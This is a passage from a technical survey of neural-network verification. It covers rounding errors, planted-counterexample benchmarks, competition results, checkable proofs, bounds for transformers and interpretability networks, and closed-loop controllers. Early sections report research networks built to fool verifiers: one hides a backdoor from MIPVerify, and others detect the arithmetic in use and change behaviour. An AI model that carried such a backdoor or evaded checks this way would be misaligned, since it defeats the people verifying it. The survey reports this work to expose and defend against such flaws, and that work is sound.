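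These images had almost no margin by design, so the results don't show how often ordinary proofs fail. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the versions with changed brightness. The search always succeeded when the correct class led by less than 0.00000083 at the starting point, and it sometimes succeeded with larger leads, up to 0.00032. For a normally trained network with a comfortable margin, rounding is probably a minor concern.

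The risk is greater when an untrusted party supplies the network. Jia and Rinard built a network that CROWN declared robust, and then found misclassified inputs for all five implementations. Their design exploited a common shortcut in which verifiers merge a layer of always-active ReLUs with the next layer. On the two-digit computer, merging the layers of the small network gives 2·x1 = 2 at (1, 0.25), while running them separately gives 2.1.

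In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues constructed networks for which MIPVerify also gave wrong answers, and showed that it could miss a hidden backdoor. Slightly perturbing the weights before verification exposed their construction, but they expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

*No Soundness in the Real World* extends the criticism to verifiers that round their own calculations safely. Such a verifier can correctly bound the network's exact output, but the deployed program's rounded output can fall outside those bounds. The researchers showed this by building networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

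### Closing the numerical gap

A simple precaution is to verify a slightly larger perturbation radius than necessary. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing unless the rounding error has a known bound, and the error can be large in a manipulated network. An exact solver that works with fractions would remove rounding errors from the verifier, but it would be slow. The deployed program would also still round its own calculations.

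A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and add an allowance for rounding in the deployed program. The result then holds only for implementations the allowance covers, so a switch to Winograd convolution or lower-precision hardware could invalidate it.

Quantisation, which restricts weights and activations to fixed steps, can remove the difference between computed and exact sums. If activations are multiples of s0 and weights are multiples of s1, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s0·s1. If the program's error is at most E and s0·s1 is greater than 2E, the computed sum is less than s0·s1/2 from the exact one, so rounding it to the nearest multiple of s0·s1 gives the exact value on any machine. With steps of 0.1 for both, for example, rounding removes any error below 0.005.

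Few competition tools claim to handle rounding safely. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic. Their description in the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues limits this claim to CPUs, but PyRAT ran on a GPU machine that year.

### Hidden counterexamples

Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance in the vision-transformer benchmark, but the organisers later found that these results were unsound because of problems with an external solver. No participant had found a counterexample for any of the instances, so no other tool's answer contradicted Marabou's.

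Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, addressed this problem by training networks with counterexamples whose locations they knew in advance. For each network, the procedure was:

1. Generate 20 random inputs with random labels, and draw a box around each.
2. In ten of the boxes, choose a random point close to a corner and assign it the wrong label.
3. Train the network to misclassify these ten points, but only by a small margin, because a larger one makes them easier to find.
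4. At the same time, use adversarial training to make the network classify the rest of every box correctly.
5. Attack the finished network with much stronger searches, and discard any instance in which they find a counterexample.

Steps 3 and 4 work against each other. Training only on the latest adversarial examples kept undoing earlier progress, so the researchers reused the examples from the last 300 rounds. Ten boxes have no planted points, so developers can't assume that every "verified" answer is wrong.

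The procedure produced 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. The networks are small, with 10 to 75 inputs, so that many tools can process them. In two networks examined more closely, the planted counterexamples were on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 away from a correctly classified input. The perturbation radii were 0.5 and 0.2, so a search must find a very small region.

Zhou and colleagues gave each tool 100 seconds per instance. These are the numbers of false proofs on the network types where they found any:

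| Tool | Average pooling (20 counterexamples) | Tanh (18) | Vision transformer (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported |

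The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from the auto_LiRPA library, which the tools use to compute bounds and which handled average pooling incorrectly. An average pooling layer averages the values in a small window, then moves the window by a set step. The library computed bounds as if the step always equalled the window's width, and gave wrong bounds without a warning when it didn't. Its developers have since fixed this. Marabou's developers suspected that its error came from its interaction with the solver Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

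Agreement between two verifiers can be weak evidence when they share a library. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use different search methods but share a library, and both reported the same false specifications as proved.

SoundnessBench can expose errors but can't establish that a tool has none. PyRAT gave no false proofs, but it didn't find any of the hidden counterexamples either. The benchmark would also miss an error in a type of layer it doesn't contain. Some tools have internal checks for errors. ACT, for example, runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with its computed bounds. A result outside the bounds reveals an error even when nobody knows whether the specification holds.

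### Checking a counterexample

A counterexample is easier to check than a proof, but rounding complicates this too. Suppose a tool has to decide whether the small network satisfies y ≤ 2. This specification is true, but a checker that tolerates small errors is in effect testing a slightly different one, which is false. If the checker allows inputs to exceed their limits by 0.0001, it accepts (1.0001, 0), where the output is 2.0002, as a counterexample. If it instead allows the same error in the output, it accepts (1, 0).

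Earlier competitions allowed such tolerances, so the organisers could in principle have had to accept both a proof and a counterexample for the same instance. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter procedure for 2026. The organisers run each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on a CPU:

| Input | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| within its exact limits | violates the specification exactly | correct, and counts as evidence against "unsat" answers |
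| within its exact limits | violates it only with a tolerance of up to 0.0001 | full points, but does not count against "unsat" answers |
| outside its limits | any | incorrect |
| within its exact limits | does not violate it even with the tolerance | incorrect |

For y ≤ 2, the organisers would reject (1.0001, 0). They would give full points for (1, 0) even though no counterexample exists, but this answer could not make another tool lose points for a correct proof. The procedure is reproducible, but its verdict depends on one implementation's rounding, so another machine could classify the same input differently if it is near the limit.

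### Incorrect answers in 2026

The 2026 report counts incorrect results together with missing counterexamples, so its totals don't show how many false proofs there were. Here are the totals for the regular track and the benchmarks they came from:

| Tool | Total | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 from safeNLP, the rest from 16 others |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 from safeNLP, 8 from SoundnessBench |
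| nnenum | 58 | 54 from safeNLP, 2 from malware classification, 1 from ACAS Xu, 1 from safety certificates for controllers |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 from distribution shifts, 3 from ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. This kind of error makes a tool unreliable in practice, but it doesn't produce false proofs.

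The stricter rule may also explain some of NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on safeNLP, because it now rejects an input that lies even slightly outside the input limits. The tool came second in 2025, and the reports for both years list the same version of its code.

Excluding Agate, the tools gave 180 incorrect answers, 140 of them on safeNLP. The safeNLP networks are tiny, so a small network doesn't guarantee a reliable answer. SuperSimple's 14 errors on SAT ReLU also show that an implementation of a sound method can give wrong answers.

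### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also justify an "unsat" answer with a proof that a much simpler program can check. The proof mainly uses the fact that any solution to a list of linear inequalities also satisfies their sum, even after each inequality is multiplied by a nonnegative number. If the variables cancel in the sum and leave a false statement, such as 0 ≤ −0.5, the inequalities have no solution. Conversely, Farkas' lemma states that whenever a list of linear inequalities has no solution, some choice of multipliers produces such a contradiction. These multipliers form a Farkas certificate.

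For the specification y ≤ 2.5, the search in the section on branch and bound closed three cases. In each of them, a weighted sum of inequalities gives y ≤ 2:

| Case | What holds for y | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | y ≤ 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 | 1 for this inequality, 0.5 for x1 ≤ 1, 0.5 for −x2 ≤ 1 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | y = 2·x1 | 2 for x1 ≤ 1 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | y = x1 + x2 | 1 for x1 ≤ 1, 1 for x2 ≤ 1 |

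A counterexample would need y ≥ 2.5, which is the same as −y ≤ −2.5. Adding this to y ≤ 2 gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so none of the cases contains a counterexample.

The checker goes through the proof as follows:

1. It reads the network and the specification and writes down their constraints.
2. It confirms that every split covers both z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 for the chosen neuron, so that no inputs are missing.
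3. It confirms every bound that the proof uses. In the case z1 ≤ 0, the upper line for the second ReLU depends on −2 ≤ z2 ≤ 2, which follows from the limits on x1 and x2.
4. For each closed case, it adds the inequalities with the given multipliers and checks that the result is impossible.

The checker doesn't need to search, choose splits or optimise bounds. It can also use exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors in the check.

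Omri Isac and colleagues added proofs of this kind to Marabou in 2022. On ACAS Xu, they produced proofs in almost all cases with little extra running time. Their checker was an ordinary C++ program, which could contain errors. Remi Desmartin and colleagues later wrote a checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. This checker uses exact arithmetic, and they formally proved that it accepts only valid proofs.

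Proof size is a problem for long searches. Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per network for ACAS Xu property 1, and each network has 305 neurons, including the outputs. A proof of this length with one multiplier per neuron for each closed case would contain about 11 million numbers, or 90 megabytes at eight bytes each. An hour of beta-CROWN at 1,760 parts per second would produce about 3.2 million closed cases. For a network with 3,000 neurons, the multipliers would take about 75 gigabytes.

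Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer developed a more compact format that several verifiers can produce. It stores only the tree of active and inactive neurons, without the multipliers. Their checker therefore has to prove that each closed case contains no counterexample, which takes more computation. If a checker uses a floating-point solver for this step, its result again depends on that solver's rounding. They tested their checker on 400 problems with 16 networks, and it performed much better than earlier checkers.

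Many fast verifiers simplify a network before verifying it, and an ordinary Marabou proof doesn't cover the simplification. In 2025, Yizhak Elboher and colleagues proposed dividing the proof into two parts. One shows that the simplified network satisfies the specification, and the other shows that if it does, the original network does too. They described the work as preliminary.

Farkas certificates are enough for networks made of linear pieces. For curved functions such as tanh, or for the products in a transformer's attention layers, a proof must also justify the linear bounds on these functions. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require proofs for "unsat" answers, although Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal.

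A checker can also interpret the network incorrectly. If it relied on the same wrong assumption about average pooling as auto_LiRPA, it would accept a proof about a different network from the one in the file. Even if the checker used the right network and exact arithmetic, the proof would not cover rounding in the deployed program.

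## Transformers and language models

Transformer layers are harder to bound than the layers of a ReLU network because they multiply uncertain values by each other as well as by fixed weights. Almost all current language models are transformers, and they have far more of these layers than the transformers in the competition.

### What attention adds

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, its embedding. Each layer then updates the vector at every position. An attention head does this in four steps:

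1. It multiplies the vector at each position i by three fixed matrices, which gives a query qi, a key ki and a value vi.
2. It computes a score for every pair of positions, aij = (qi·kj)/√d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors.
3. The softmax function turns the scores at position i into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight sij is exp(aij) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all j.
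4. The output at position i is the average of the values vj, weighted by sij.

When the input varies, so do the queries, keys, attention weights and values, so steps 2 and 4 multiply two uncertain quantities. Attention also spreads uncertainty quickly, because a changed token can affect every position that attends to it, however far away, whereas a changed pixel affects only nearby positions in the first layer of a convolutional network.

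### Bounding a product

Suppose x lies in [lx, ux] and y lies in [ly, uy]. Then ux − x and y − ly are never negative, so their product isn't either. Expanding (ux − x)·(y − ly) ≥ 0 gives a linear upper bound on x·y, and the other combinations of limits give three more bounds:

- x·y ≤ ux·y + ly·x − ux·ly
- x·y ≤ lx·y + uy·x − lx·uy
- x·y ≥ lx·y + ly·x − lx·ly
- x·y ≥ ux·y + uy·x − ux·uy

These are the McCormick inequalities, named after a 1976 paper by Garth McCormick. A verifier can use them in backward substitution, just as it uses the lines above and below a ReLU.

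Suppose the small network multiplied z1 = x1 + x2 by z2 = x1 − x2. Both range over [−2, 2], so the first two inequalities give z1·z2 ≤ 4 − 4·x2 and z1·z2 ≤ 4 + 4·x2. At x2 = 0 both bounds are 4, no better than the bound from multiplying the intervals. The product equals x1² − x2², so its true maximum is 1.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this loss by keeping products as polynomials, using zonotopes extended with products of the shared variables. In the example, the verifier multiplies out the two expressions, the x1·x2 terms cancel, and x1² − x2² remains. Each square lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier gets the exact bounds, −1 and 1. On a tiny transformer with 16 numbers per token, this method certified attention patterns about as often as attacks failed to break them. CROWN's certification rate was between 7.5 and more than 40 percentage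 points lower.

But multiplying a query and a key with 100 terms each can produce 10,000 terms, and later layers multiply the results again. So the verifier has to keep the largest terms and replace the rest with intervals.

### How the error compounds

The gap between the McCormick bounds and xy is largest at the center of the box, where it is a quarter of the two widths multiplied together. If x and y can each move by r in either direction, this gap is r², so doubling r quadruples it.

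If each layer's linear terms leave the radius of the bounds unchanged, but each output also adds up ten products, the radius grows from r to r + 10·r² at every layer, even though the network's actual values may hardly change. Starting from 0.01, the radius is 0.018 after five layers, 0.061 after ten, 0.58 after 13 and 162 after 15. Starting from 0.02, it reaches 33 after nine layers.

Real transformers limit this growth because attention weights can't exceed 1 and normalisation rescales the vectors, but the resulting limits are wide. After normalisation, a vector's d coordinates have a mean of 0 and their squares add up to d, so no coordinate can exceed √(d − 1). For GPT-2 small, an early language model with 768 numbers per token, this limit is about 27.7 before the layer applies its learned scaling. The limit is the same for every input, so it gives no information specific to a particular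 sentence.

### Softmax and normalisation

Softmax can turn moderate uncertainty about scores into large uncertainty about attention weights. If two tokens both have a score of 0, each gets a weight of 0.5. If each score can move up or down by as much as 1, each weight can be anything from 0.12 to 0.88.

The verifier can recover some precision by requiring the weights to add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which s1 lies in [0.5, 0.7], s2 in [0.3, 0.5] and s3 in [0.2, 0.4]. The intervals alone would allow s2 to equal s1, but the three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and s1 is larger than s2.

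Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which also depends on the input. Dividing by a small, uncertain standard deviation can greatly amplify a change in the input. For example, layer normalisation maps (0.1, −0.1) to roughly (1, −1) and (−0.1, 0.1) to roughly (−1, 1), so a change of 0.2 in each coordinate grows to roughly 2.

Batch normalisation avoids this problem. After training, it uses fixed means and standard deviations, so a verifier can treat it as a linear layer.

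### From small text models to vision transformers

In 2020, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues extended CROWN's linear bounds to transformers. In 2021, Gregory Bonaert and colleagues published DeepT, which uses zonotopes adapted to softmax and the products in attention. On average, it certified perturbation radii 28 times larger than earlier methods. It also verified classifiers on long texts in which an attacker could replace every word with a synonym.

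The competition's vision transformers show what later tools can attempt with whole models. Ladner and colleagues describe the two networks:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size | 16 × 16 pixels | 8 × 8 pixels |
| Normalisation | batch | batch |
| Training radius | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Weight of the interval loss in training | 0 | 0.01 |

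The images are 32 by 32 pixels, so the first network divides each into only 4 patches and the second into 16. Even on these small networks, α,β-CROWN settled only 61.5% of the instances at a perturbation radius of 1/255. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, more than 1,600 times as many as either network.

### Changing words and changing embeddings

A specification for a language model should cover different texts, but there are too many to list. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 sequences of 20 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that clever sampling can't solve this. If a verifier can only run the model and look at its output, any sequence it hasn't tried could be the only counterexample.

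Restricting the changes to synonyms can still leave too many sentences to check one by one. If each of 20 words has five possible versions, there are about 95 trillion sentences, and a computer checking a million per second would need about three years.

Most verifiers allow a continuous range of embeddings. The simplest version lets every coordinate change by up to ε. However, a model has only one embedding for each token in its vocabulary, and a small box around a token's embedding may contain no other token's embedding. Zhang and colleagues report that their radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are between 3% and 7% of the distance to the nearest token replacement, so a proof at these radii covers only the original text.

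Another approach builds the input set from synonyms. For each position, the verifier forms the convex hull of the embeddings of the original word and its synonyms, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. The set of all inputs with one point from each hull covers all 95 trillion sentences at once. It also includes vectors halfway between "doctor" and "physician", which correspond to no word. A paraphrase that changes the word order can still fall outside the set.

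The choice of input set can change the result. Zhang and colleagues compared two attention heads in BERT-tiny, a small text classifier. Both heads passed all the tests in a box of radius 0.002. But over sets built from five paraphrases of a sentence, one head kept its main attention target in 43–57% of cases and the other in 0–57%. The embedding gap described in the section on specifications therefore affects claims about a model's internal parts as well as its final answers.

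### What researchers have verified in language models

Two 2026 papers applied formal verification to parts of GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues checked attention heads, while Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked networks that researchers use to interpret a model's internal state:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Ladner and Althoff |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters |
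| Perturbation | each coordinate of every token's embedding changes by up to ε | any point in the convex hull of sampled internal states |
| Property | a head's largest attention weight stays on the same token | an interpretable network stays within δ of what it imitates |
| Part covered | heads in the first layer, with weaker evidence for later ones | one layer at a time, without attention |

The developers of NeuralSAT have also worked on language models. Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen describe their 2026 paper on ZonoGPT as a step towards an abstract domain for large GPT models. An abstract domain is a family of sets, such as zonotopes, that a verifier uses to enclose possible values.

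#### Attention heads

Interpretability researchers often examine what an attention head does on individual sentences. Earlier work identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer as "duplicate-token heads", which attend to the earlier occurrence of a repeated word. Zhang and colleagues tested this behavior on 60 sentences with a repeated name, checking whether a head's largest attention weight would stay on the same token for all embeddings in a box.

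Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the verifier only has to show that one score always exceeds the others. At ε = 0.0005, head 10 passed on all 60 sentences, while head 1 passed on only one. At 0.001, head 10 still passed on 95%, but at 0.002 it failed too. Even without a perturbation, head 1 showed the expected pattern on only 36 sentences. A proof can fail because the bounds are too loose, even if attention doesn't move, but the large difference suggests that the two heads are not equally reliable.

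For later layers, the method approximates all preceding layers by a linear function around the original input. A sound proof then requires a guaranteed limit on the approximation error. The method includes a formula for such a limit, but the reported results use a tighter one estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A sampled estimate can miss the worst case, so these results are not sound in the sense that verification requires, although Zhang and colleagues call all their certificates sound and found no counterexample in 450 tests.

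Running time also rises quickly. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. Sampling and attacks found no violation in 90.9% of cases.

#### Interpretable replacement networks

The internal state of a language model is hard to read because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network whose neurons are mostly inactive and easier to label. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the model's internal state, while a transcoder reproduces the output of a layer's feed-forward part. If this second network is inaccurate, its labels can be misleading. Ladner and Althoff give an example in which a small change of wording switches a sentence's active labels from culturing a pathogen to workplace culture.

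The first tests used attacks that changed the input text. In GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym left about 11 of the 20 most active neurons still in the top 20, averaged over the layers. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about five remained.

They then used CORA to bound how inaccurate the replacement could be. The method resembles the comparison of two runs in the section on specifications:

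1. Run the model on variants of a sentence and collect its internal states at one layer.
2. Take the convex hull of these states as the input set.
3. Build a network that subtracts the replacement's output from what it should reproduce.
4. Search for the smallest δ for which the verifier can prove that no coordinate of the difference exceeds δ.

For the autoencoder at layer 1, δ was below 1, but this error is not small, because changing the input shifted the model's own internal state by similar amounts. δ was larger at later layers. Loose bounds do not fully explain the increase, because attacks also found larger errors there.

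Including bounds in the training loss, as in certified training, reduced δ by about 90% for the autoencoder at layer 6. However, the verifier could still prove for only two or three of the top 20 neurons that they would remain in the top 20. Ladner and Althoff think GPT-2 itself is probably responsible. A verifier can't prove robustness that the model lacks, and GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym replacements.

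The proofs also don't cover the full computation from input sentence to output in GPT-2. The hull in step 2 contains the sampled states, but other allowed sentences could produce states outside it. To cover the whole model, Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block separately and checking that every output of one block lies in the input set of the next. Their present sets are too small for this, by a factor of five at layer 6. They leave bounds for the whole model to future work because current methods give enclosures too wide to be useful after several layers.

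### Extracting an automaton

One could replace the transformer with a simpler model, such as a weighted automaton, instead of bounding it directly. A weighted automaton has finitely many states and a weight on each transition between them. It assigns a number to every text by multiplying the weights along each possible path and adding the results. Established algorithms can compare, simplify and check such automata.

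Agarwal and colleagues build one from a transformer with a single attention layer. They first rewrite attention so that it reads the text one token at a time, updating a total of the exponentiated scores and a weighted average of the values. Suppose two tokens have exponentiated scores of 1 and 3 and values of 4 and 8. The total is 4 and the weighted average is 7. If the next token has an exponentiated score of 4 and a value of 1, the total becomes 8 and the average becomes (4·7 + 4·1)/8 = 4. The paper's formula then divides by the total once more, which appears to be a mistake because the average is already normalised.

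This rewriting is exact, but the scores depend on the query of the last token, so the procedure needs the last token before it can process the first. It also has infinitely many states, because the total and the average can take infinitely many values.

The second step therefore approximates the function with an automaton. It builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, where each cell contains the model's output for that combination. If a few patterns are enough to build the whole table, a small automaton can reproduce it. Standard linear algebra finds the best approximation with a chosen number of patterns.

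The table soon becomes too large as the beginnings and endings get longer. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a table of beginnings and endings of at most one token each already has about 2.5 billion entries. Allowing up to two tokens each raises this to about 6 × 10^18. Another limitation is that a proof about the automaton applies to the transformer only as far as the approximation error is known.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a statistical test that uses samples of a model's outputs to check whether an automaton describes its distribution closely enough. The test can be run without access to the weights, but a close match doesn't rule out rare failures. If the absolute differences in probability across all texts add up to 0.02, the model could still produce a forbidden text 1% of the time even if the automaton never does.

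### Compact proofs

Another approach uses an explanation of how a model works to shorten the proof. Jason Gross and colleagues tried this in 2024 with 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Testing a model on every list of four numbers from 0 to 63 would give its exact accuracy, but it would take about 16.8 million runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the length of the list.

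The models mostly work by attending more strongly to larger numbers and copying the number they attend to. A proof can use this to handle many lists together. For example, it can group all lists with the same largest number, compute the least attention that number can receive, and assume that the other numbers distort the output as much as possible. If the model would still output the largest number, it is correct on every list in the group. Counting the lists in all the groups proved correct gives a lower bound on accuracy over all inputs.

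Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but less so when they used a more accurate explanation of the model. The main difficulty was the part of the weights that the explanation left out, which looked like random noise. Much of this noise probably cancels in practice, but a short proof has to assume that all the small errors add up.

Later work extended the idea to other small models. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues found that, in a transformer that adds numbers modulo a fixed value, the feed-forward layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle. They used this to bound the layer more efficiently. Wilson Wu and colleagues examined networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine permutations of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than testing every input and guaranteed at least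 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Testing every input was already easy, however, because the 120 permutations form only 14,400 pairs.

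## Controllers in a closed loop

The specifications so far concern a single run of a network, or a comparison between two. A controller runs many times in a row, and each of its actions changes the input it receives next. If the system is in state x(t), the network f chooses the action u(t) = f(x(t)), and the dynamics g determine the next state:

x(t+1) = g(x(t), u(t)).

The dynamics describe how the controlled system, such as a car or a drone, responds to an action.

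Proving that each action is sensible doesn't prove that the loop is safe. Suppose x is a position on a line, the target is 0, and each action shifts the position, so that g(x, u) = x + u. A reasonable specification for one call is that the network pushes towards the target, with u ≤ 0 when x ≥ 0 and u ≥ 0 when x ≤ 0. A network that computes u = −2.5·x satisfies this everywhere. But the next position is x − 2.5·x = −1.5·x, so the system overshoots further each time. From 0.1 it moves to −0.15, then to 0.225, and after ten steps it is 5.8 away from the target.

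If the dynamics are piecewise linear, a verifier could join one copy of the controller per step into a single large network. For a controller with 300 ReLUs and 50 steps, this network would have 15,000 ReLUs, so most closed-loop tools handle one step at a time.

### Enclosing the reachable states

This method, reachability analysis, works as follows:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible initial state.
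2. Bound the network's actions over this set.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the system can reach before the controller acts again.
4. Compare the new set with the specification, then repeat from step 2.

Any error in one round enlarges the starting set for the next. Take a better controller, u = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x), which always equals −0.5·x. The distance to the target then halves at every step. If x starts in [−1, 1], intervals put u in [−0.5, 0.5] and the next position in [−1.5, 1.5], because they lose the information that the action opposes the position. A zonotope keeps this connection. It gives u = −0.5·x with an error of up to 0.25, so the next position lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. These are the largest distances from the target:

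| Step | True value | Intervals | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 | 0.056 |

The interval bounds grow by a factor of 1.5 per step, exactly as fast as the true distance under the bad controller.

Physical systems also keep moving between control steps, usually according to a differential equation. Several tools enclose this motion with Taylor models, each a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with CROWN's linear bounds on the network. If the enclosure becomes too wide, a tool can split the initial set and analyse each part separately.

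### What the tools can handle

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verifying physical systems, has a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's eighth edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The organisers reused all the benchmarks and the hardware from 2025, when a fifth tool, NNV, also took part. The four returning tools proved and refuted essentially the same specifications as in 2025. The main change was in speed. For example, JuliaReach's time on one double-pendulum problem fell from 40 to 14 minutes.

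These are seven of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Control steps | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | proved by all four tools |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | proved by three tools |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | proved by CORA and CROWN-Reach |
| Airplane | 12 | – | 20 | counterexample from three tools |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | proved by CORA and CROWN-Reach |
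| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | unsolved |
| CartPole | 4 | – | 500 | proved only for a smaller initial set |

The networks in the 12 benchmarks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, whereas the largest network in VNN-COMP has 13.6 million neurons. The periods are also short, from 0.4 to 40 seconds for the continuous-time benchmarks.

The quadrotor must climb to a set height and stay there, starting from a range of positions and speeds. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only when every initial range was a hundredth as wide.

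CartPole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, has few state variables but many control steps. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and the specification covers 8 to 10 seconds after the start. CORA succeeded after reducing each initial range to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original set's volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency makes the enclosures too loose for most tools.

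The docking problem has simple dynamics but a nonlinear specification, because the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and both speed and distance are Euclidean lengths. Simulations looked stable, but CORA's enclosure grew too large to prove anything. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of initial speeds.

The way a controller is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. The navigation benchmark includes two controllers with the same architecture, a standard one trained on individual states and one trained on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the other. JuliaReach could verify only the one trained on sets.

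The verification result can also depend on how the tool models the loop. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its torque every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. Three tools proved the specification, but the fourth, immrax, which models the controller as reacting continuously, found a violation with the same network. A proof for one control frequency therefore may not hold for another.

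VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend, adds a person to the loop. Its specification requires the aircraft to stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder for ten seconds, whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses. With up to three choices per second, there can be 59,049 sequences. CORA and CROWN-Reach checked only two strategies: always taking the middle acceleration, or always taking the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. The second is greedy, so it may not be the worst over ten seconds. These were their results for an aircraft that starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder:

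| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Greedy worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | counterexample |
| 25.5 | counterexample | counterexample |
| 28.5 | counterexample | counterexample |

The counterexamples in the last two rows don't necessarily reveal a fault in the network. The strongest permitted upward acceleration is a third of gravity. Even if the pilot applied it from the first second, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second would be only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds, so no advisory could prevent the violation. The specification also ignores the horizontal separation, which is still 25 seconds at the start, so these violations are not near-collisions.

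### Certificates for unlimited time

Reachability over 50 steps doesn't establish what happens at step 51. A certificate can cover unlimited time with a proof about a single step. A barrier certificate is a function B that marks a set of states, those with B(x) ≤ 0, and meets three conditions:

- **Start:** B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
- **Safety:** every state with B(x) ≤ 0 satisfies the safety limits.
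- **Forward invariance:** if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(g(x, f(x))) ≤ 0.

The system starts in the marked set and no step can leave it, so every later state is safe.

Each condition is an ordinary verification query if B and the dynamics are available as networks. For forward invariance, an engineer joins the controller, the dynamics and B into one network with input x and outputs b = B(x) and b′ = B(g(x, f(x))). A counterexample is a state with b ≤ 0 and b′ > 0.

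For the controller u = −0.5·x, let B(x) = |x| − 1, which two ReLUs can compute, so the marked set is [−1, 1]. One step from this set ends in [−0.75, 0.75] by the earlier zonotope bound, so the set is forward invariant. The bound is loose, but this does no harm because the verifier never has to carry it into a second step.

A Lyapunov function V proves that the system approaches its target. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step:

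V(g(x, f(x))) < V(x) for every x other than the target with V(x) ≤ c.

Under standard continuity conditions, the system then converges to the target from any state in this region if the verified input range contains the whole region. In continuous time, V's rate of change must be negative instead.

The decrease in V shrinks to zero near the target, which leaves a verifier no margin. Queries can therefore use a ring, c1 < V(x) < c2, that excludes the area immediately around the target. With V(x) = |x| and the controller u = −0.5·x, V falls by at least 0.05 everywhere in the ring from 0.1 to 1. This proves that the system comes within 0.1 of the target, but proving that it stays there requires a separate invariance check.

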